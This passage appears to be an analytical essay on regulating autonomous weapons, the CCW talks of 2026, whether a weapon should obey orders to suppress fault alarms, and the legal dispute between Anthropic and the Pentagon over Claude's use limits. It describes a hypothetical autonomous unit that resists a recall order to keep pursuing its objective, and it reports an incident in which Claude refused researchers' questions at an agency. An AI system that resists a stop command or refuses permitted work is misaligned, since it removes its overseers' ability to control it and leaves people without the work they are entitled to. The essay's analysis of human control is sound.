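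The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers this prohibition essential. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asked for two rules that the draft lacked. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The other would limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The second rule would still let the battery shoot at missiles but would not protect an airliner that a faulty IFF set had made look like a military aircraft.

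The draft does more to address operators who trust a weapon too much than operators who have stopped believing its alarms, and no clause covers false alarms. Under the draft, states should train operators in the weapon's limitations and take measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports without checking it.

The text's support for record-keeping weakened in the last weeks of the talks. The ICRC's paper describes a requirement in the July 2026 draft that the operation of autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability was the closest the draft came to requiring a log. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text mentions none of these four qualities, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The December draft required states to have effective ways to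 investigate incidents that may have violated humanitarian law. If the adopted text kept that duty, a state that let crews switch off the log would find it hard to fulfil.

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

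The meeting ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews reports that a group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a critical and partly second-hand account of the final night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions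 was gone.

The conference's president confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. But he expected the new talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

Supporters of binding rules sometimes cite numbers much larger or smaller than 100 because they count different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. In November, the ICRC pointed to 163 states that had called through a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations on an instrument. A state could support that call without committing itself to a binding treaty.

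### Reviewing a weapon with its alarms suppressed

When states that have joined Additional Protocol I develop or acquire a new weapon, Article 36 already requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article sets no specific requirements for alarms, overrides, stop controls or logs. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its directive requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons and of modifications to them.

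Article 36 does not prescribe any tests, so it does not expressly require reviewers to try the weapon with its alarms suppressed, but there is a good argument that they should examine that condition. Nobody can foresee every way a crew might misuse a weapon, but using a bypass that the designers built for battle is not misuse. If reviewers assess the battery only with its IFF interlock working, they miss the condition in which it is most likely to attack a friendly aircraft.

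The American directive comes closer to requiring such tests. It defines an operating state as one or more variables that reflect the weapon's status. Any operating state added or revised after the weapon's initial operational testing must undergo suitable further tests, as directed by the Pentagon's testing office. A battery with its IFF interlock bypassed is plausibly in a different operating state from one with the interlock active, so if engineers added the bypass after the initial tests, the office would have good grounds to order more.

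Testing every combination of bypassed protections soon becomes impossible as the number of protections grows. Three that a crew can bypass independently give eight states, and twenty give more than a million. For each state, the reviewers would need about 3,000 simulated approaches without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the battery would fire on fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000.

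If the software allowed only one bypass at a time, twenty protections would give 21 states and about 63,000 approaches, which a simulator could handle. Reviewers could reduce the number further by covering only the protections that affect what the weapon hits, which would leave out the motor's cut-out.

Article 36 review is harder for networked weapons. In EJIL: Talk!, Sari argues that the UN experts' definition could extend it to sensors and other equipment that merely might contribute to an attack. A reviewer might therefore have to consider what happens when a distant radar's crew silences an alarm and the battery keeps using the radar's data.

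American reviewers may also have little time. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum in September 2026 to get counter-drone systems to troops faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

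A new IFF bypass should count as such a change. The ten days start only once the lawyers have the information, so they could first ask for test results with the interlock bypassed. But under the memorandum, commanders must also weigh the risk of delay, and a lawyer who delays a weapon during a wave of drone attacks will be under pressure to accept the results already available.

### Whether a weapon may refuse the order

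The American directive, the UN experts' December draft and Article 36 do not specify whether a weapon may or must refuse an order to suppress its warnings. NATO's guidance on munitions software comes closer, because it permits a battleshort only for conditions that engineers have analysed beforehand. However, designers may adapt that guidance to each weapon.

The American clause on ending an engagement allows a battery that cannot stay within the commander's limits either to end the engagement or to request input from the operator. The clause therefore permits both a battery that refuses to continue and one that continues when ordered to.

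The UN draft states that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The battery therefore cannot have a legal duty to refuse an order, although a treaty could require states to build weapons that do. The draft's call for human control does not settle which design is better. A commander could argue that a weapon that refuses an order takes control away from people. A designer could answer that the draft calls for human control to ensure compliance with the law, and that the engineers exercised that control when they programmed the refusal.

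A manufacturer could sell the battery to one government with software that carries out the order and to another with software that rejects it, and neither version would break an express rule in any of these texts.

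## Whether the weapon should obey

The rules permit both a weapon that obeys an order to suppress its alarms and one that refuses, so a government has to choose between them on other grounds. Supporters of either design can appeal to meaningful human control, which calls for both knowledge of a weapon and power over it. A commander who suppresses an alarm exercises that power but reduces what people know about the weapon.

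### Two conditions for human control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts about its surroundings. Tracing requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use it and who understood both its capabilities and their own responsibility for it.

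The commander of the hypothetical battery has reasons to stop cruise missiles and to spare friendly aircraft. If he bypasses the IFF interlock and the IFF set really has failed, the battery obeys him but no longer responds to his reason to spare friendly aircraft. Hiding the alarm weakens tracing instead, because whoever takes over the console will not understand what the weapon is likely to do.

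Bayes' rule can roughly show how much a hidden alarm matters. Suppose one in ten aircraft near the airfield is hostile, hostile aircraft never answer the IFF challenge, and friendly aircraft fail to answer 2% of the time. If the IFF set is broken, no aircraft appears to answer.

| State of the IFF set | Chance that an aircraft showing no reply is hostile |
|---|---|
| Certainly working | 85% |
| One failed self-test | 63% |
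| Two independent failed self-tests | 14% |
| Certainly broken | 10% |

If someone on the previous watch hid two failed tests, the new operator will think a silent aircraft is 85% likely to be hostile when the right figure is 14%. The operator can still approve or stop every shot, but doesn't know about the failed tests, which should change the decision.

The two conditions do not settle whether the weapon should obey or refuse. An engineer who understood the battery and wrote its refusal rule might satisfy the tracing condition just as well as a commander. "The relevant human reasons" might be those of the commander, the engineer or the passengers overhead.

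*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct from indirect control. Direct control concerns how far a system depends on people, for example whether an operator can override its decision. Indirect control is the trust people can have in its performance. An override gives the commander more direct control over a weapon that the alarm has given him reason to trust less.

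They also quote an American delegation to the UN experts, which said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little or no judgement. The same is presumably true of an operator who dismisses alarms by reflex. But the delegation added that automation can be a way of implementing human judgement, and a supporter of refusal could quote that just as fairly.

### When the power to override is real

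A key and a code formally allow the commander to override an alarm, but he has real power to decide only if he can learn enough in the time available to have a good reason for overriding the alarm or heeding it.

Suppose the commander needs 25 seconds to think properly about an alarm, 10 to learn what failed and 15 to ask someone outside the cabin, such as the air traffic controller. The override sequence takes another 15 seconds. The cruise missile in the earlier example arrives 80 seconds after the radar detects it. If the battery has to fire at least 30 seconds before the missile arrives, the commander has 50 seconds, enough for one considered override. If he overrides all three alarms, at least two of those decisions will be close to guesses.

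A commander who has enough time to decide may still decide badly. An armed force could test this in a simulator by mixing raids in which an override would be right with raids in which it would be wrong. If commanders approve 95% of the good overrides and 90% of the bad ones, requiring their approval adds almost no protection. If they approve 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, they are exercising judgement, though imperfectly. Running the same raids with a battery that refuses overrides would show which design loses fewer people.

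### The case for obedience

The argument for obedience usually starts with authority. The state has given the commander lawful authority over the battery and can hold him to account for how he uses it. The battery has no rank, so if it declines an order he was entitled to give, the decision passes to an engineer who is nowhere near the raid. But the commander's authority has limits. If a general has forbidden crews to fire from a launcher with a possible misfire, a battery that blocks the launch is enforcing the general's order. A defender of obedience can answer that generals sometimes allow exceptions and that there is no way to get one in 50 seconds. Even so, authority is a reason to obey only someone who is authorized to override that particular alarm.

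The commander also has information that the battery lacks. He may know that the last evacuation flight left an hour ago, or that the IFF alarm comes from a cable that technicians have already diagnosed. But the captain of the Gettysburg had a great deal of information from outside his ship's sensors and still fired on a friendly jet. A better reason to let the commander decide is that the battery can display a fault in a second, while he has no quick way to enter everything he knows into the battery. This is a strong argument for obeying an order to continue. It also counts against obeying an order to hide the alarm, because the next commander would then decide without the facts.

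False alarms strengthen the case for obeying the operator. After a single failed IFF test on an ordinary day, the set is working properly in about 95% of cases, so a battery that refused every override would usually be refusing because of a false alarm. The earlier calculation favoured keeping the battery in automatic mode after one failed test, although an alarm that is probably false can still justify stopping a loitering munition over a town.

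An enemy might also set off alarms on purpose. Suppose the battery leaves automatic mode whenever an IFF test fails, and the enemy can make a healthy set fail its test in half of all raids. If one set in twenty is actually broken, this interference cuts the chance that an alarm signals a real fault from about 71% to about 9%. If nobody could override the battery, the enemy would have an easy way to slow its fire.

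How much this matters depends on how the enemy triggers the alarm. A jammer that makes a test fail by drowning out radio replies will also drown out replies from friendly aircraft. The battery then cannot recognise those aircraft even though its IFF set works, so the interlock is working as intended. The argument applies only if an enemy can make the test fail while leaving identification intact, which is probably harder. An enemy can also exploit a weapon that obeys overrides, by setting off alarms night after night until the crew bypass the interlock out of habit. That takes weeks, whereas an enemy who knows the weapon will refuse overrides can exploit the refusal on the first night. Designers can reduce both dangers by having the battery fall back to automatic fire against missile-like objects only, since the enemy then gains much less by triggering an alarm.

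The last premise is that a machine able to refuse one order may refuse others. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, call one version of this the "stop button problem". In their scenario, commanders try to recall an autonomous unit as a crisis eases, but the unit treats the recall as conflicting with its objective to "defend at all costs" and keeps operating. They present this as a possibility and report no case of a weapon doing it.

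An interlock that blocks fire after a failed self-test has no goal of its own, and it would not cause a weapon to refuse a recall order. The risk of such a refusal is more serious for weapons whose software learned its behaviour in training, because nobody can list in advance every command the software might not carry out. But learned software might resist a stop command with or without a list of refusals from its designers, so leaving out the list would not remove the danger. The sensible precaution is to keep refusals in fixed software and follow the one-way rule, under which no refusal can block a stop command.

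Once a weapon can refuse an order, governments and manufacturers will be tempted to add to the list of grounds for refusal. This political concern seems more realistic than the fear that a safety interlock will override its operators on its own initiative, and the answer to it depends on who controls the list.

### The case for refusal

The most natural argument for refusal is that the passengers on the airliner never agreed to fly past a battery that was choosing its own targets with a suspect IFF set. The commander accepted danger when he joined the army, but he has no right to accept it for them. However, the people in the town have not agreed to any danger either, and they will suffer if the battery refuses to stay in automatic mode and a missile gets through.

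One answer is that killing the passengers is worse than failing to save the townspeople, but that doesn't specify how many extra deaths in the town a refusal can be allowed to lead to. Another is to use the rule everyone would have chosen beforehand, without knowing whether they would be on the aircraft or in the town. They would presumably want the fewest expected deaths. On the earlier figures, they would let the commander keep the battery in full automatic mode after one failed test rather than switch to manual approval, but would want the battery to refuse after two.

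Imagined agreement is a poor substitute for actual agreement, and it is least convincing when the same people always carry the risk. For example, allied pilots who fly past the battery every day to protect a town they do not live in might reasonably choose a stricter rule than the town's residents would.

Pressure is another reason to doubt the commander's decision. The commander has less than a minute to think about misfires, whereas an engineer can take a month. The Gettysburg's captain was under similar pressure, but he also had faulty IFF equipment and a poorly informed watch, so the case cannot show how much the pressure contributed to his decision.

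The engineer can set the rule calmly, but without knowing the circumstances on the day of the raid. The commander could instead set it himself that morning, in something like the advance control directive that Devitt proposes. If the battery later rejected his override, it would be enforcing his own decision, as Ulysses' crew did when they kept him tied to the mast while he ordered them to release him. But a commander may have a good reason to change his mind. If he learns during the raid that the evacuation flight has been cancelled, his new judgement is better than the one he made that morning. Binding him in advance makes sense when the rule depends on facts that will not change by the afternoon, such as the danger of standing beside a missile that may ignite.

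Finally, a soldier should refuse plainly unlawful orders. An order to suppress an alarm is rarely plainly unlawful, and software is badly placed to judge most of those that are. A few are easy to recognise, however, such as an order to erase an air-defence battery's log after it has shot down an airliner. Engineers do not need a theory of ethics to make the battery reject that order. This would not stop every crime, because a determined criminal could destroy the evidence another way.

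Building weapons that can refuse orders may still matter, because autonomy removes people who could have refused. If an atrocity needs ten soldiers and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others, there is a 65% chance that at least one will refuse. With a single operator, the chance is 10%. The 65% figure overstates the protection, since soldiers tend to follow one another and one refusal may not stop the rest. But a state that replaces nine of the ten soldiers with software still removes a check, and a short list of built-in refusals would restore part of it.

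### Keep firing, keep the warning

Designers could combine the better parts of both arguments by having the weapon obey an order to continue but never an order to hide or erase the warning. The commander would keep the authority to act on what he knows, and everyone else in the cabin and any later investigator could still see the warning.

| Alarm | Order to continue | Order to hide or erase | What can still go wrong |
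|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating motor | Obey | Mute the sound, but keep the mark and the log | The motor burns out |
| Possible misfire | Obey | Keep a warning at the launcher as well as in the cabin | Soldiers cannot get clear |
| Failed IFF self-test | Obey | Keep a fault mark beside every aircraft that shows no reply | People in the aircraft never see the mark |

Operator override works almost perfectly for motor alarms. The commander may burn out a launcher's motor to stop a missile, and the maintenance crew will know why it failed.

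The misfire is a harder case because a warning in the cabin does not alert the soldiers outside. They need a siren or lamp at the launcher that the cabin cannot switch off. That would not help a wounded soldier who cannot walk away, so the battery should refuse to fire from that launcher, even if ordered to continue, until someone who can see it confirms that the area is clear.

With the IFF alarm, whether the weapon should obey an order to "continue" depends largely on what the commander means. Obeying is reasonable if he orders the battery to engage one object with the speed and course of a cruise missile, because he has evidence that does not come from the IFF set. But if he orders it to stay in full automatic mode, the operator has only seconds to stop a mistaken shot, so the fault mark may protect the airliner's passengers no better than if the commander had hidden the alarm.

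The compromise therefore needs an exception for people who can neither see the warning nor get out of the way. Before putting them at risk, the commander should have to name a specific target or limit automatic fire to objects that fly like missiles. The battery would then block a full IFF bypass after two failed tests. After one failed test, designers could allow a short bypass if the battery had no restricted mode, because a short bypass did better than manual approval in the earlier figures.

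A warning that the crew cannot remove may distract them, as frequent false alarms distracted the students whom Dixon and colleagues tested. Muting the sound and shrinking the warning to a small mark would reduce the distraction and still leave the next watch better informed than the watch on the Gettysburg was.

Two other objections are more specific to war. A flashing lamp can reveal a launcher's position at night, so the warning may have to reach the soldiers through their headsets. And if a drone crashes behind enemy lines with a full fault log, the enemy could use the log to learn how to defeat others like it. The drone should be able to destroy its own copy in that case, provided it has encrypted the log and sent a copy home whenever it had a link. If it never had a link, its designers will have to choose between preserving the only copy and keeping it from the enemy.

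### Who writes the refusal rule

Someone has to decide which overrides the weapon should accept. Commanders know the battle best, but a rule they can change during an attack will not restrain them. The manufacturer knows best how the weapon fails, but no voter or general chose its engineers, and it has an interest in avoiding blame. The state has the authority to decide and can weigh the defense of a town against the risk of shooting down an airliner, but it works slowly and may care more about winning than about foreign passengers.

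In 2026, the American government and one of its suppliers fought over which uses of an AI model the supplier would permit. The dispute is the clearest recent case of a company and a military each claiming the right to set limits on military AI, though it did not concern fault alarms or begin with a weapon refusing an order.

The Pentagon began using Claude, a general-purpose language model made by the American company Anthropic, in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms of use for the military barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

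Anthropic limited Claude's use in autonomous warfare mainly because it believed that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and said he was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

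Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" in a meeting, but would not let a supplier hold a veto. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that three days later he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". One of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude mid-operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is what they proposed, it would be far too slow for anything as fast as an air-defence battery.

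The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the government's case more generally. It argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The formal designation followed in early March under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

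### Two rulings on Anthropic

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic was not such an adversary. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

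Her findings of fact matter more for the refusal rule. She found that Anthropic's restrictions were "a purely contractual limit" and that the company had no technical means to enforce them, could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A week later, Michael said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

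Anthropic lost the second case. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law also covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority counted training Claude not to perform certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

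By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could change the military's model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The judges also accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

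Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had also examined what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how the military's version would behave in combat. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that the second law required malicious intent as well.

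On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and seventeen former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can keep a promise of safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

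### A refusal the buyer has asked for

Anthropic's two restrictions would not have stopped a weapon from firing. A commander who ignored them would have broken a contract, and lawyers would have argued about it afterwards. A refusal built into the battery takes effect during the raid, when nobody can renegotiate. Lin's reassurance that the company had no control over a deployed model therefore does not apply to built-in refusals. The appeals court's worry about a product that will not do what its user needs is still relevant, and it would be reasonable even if every engineer involved had good intentions.

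If the appeals court's reading stands and applies to weapon software, a manufacturer that added refusals on its own initiative could lose its government contracts. It would be much harder to accuse the manufacturer of manipulation if the Pentagon had specified the refusals.

This arrangement is also better on the merits. The manufacturer should disclose how the weapon fails and recommend refusals, and should be free not to sell if the state rejects them. The state should decide which refusals to include, test them and tell crews about them. A commander could then add restrictions for a particular day, such as a ban on IFF bypasses while an evacuation flight is due, but could not remove any that the state had set. All of them can argue their case before the weapon enters service, so they need not consult each other during a raid.

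The weakness is that a state may choose to allow no refusals. A manufacturer could then protest only by withdrawing, which may achieve little if a competitor is ready to take its place. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the designation.
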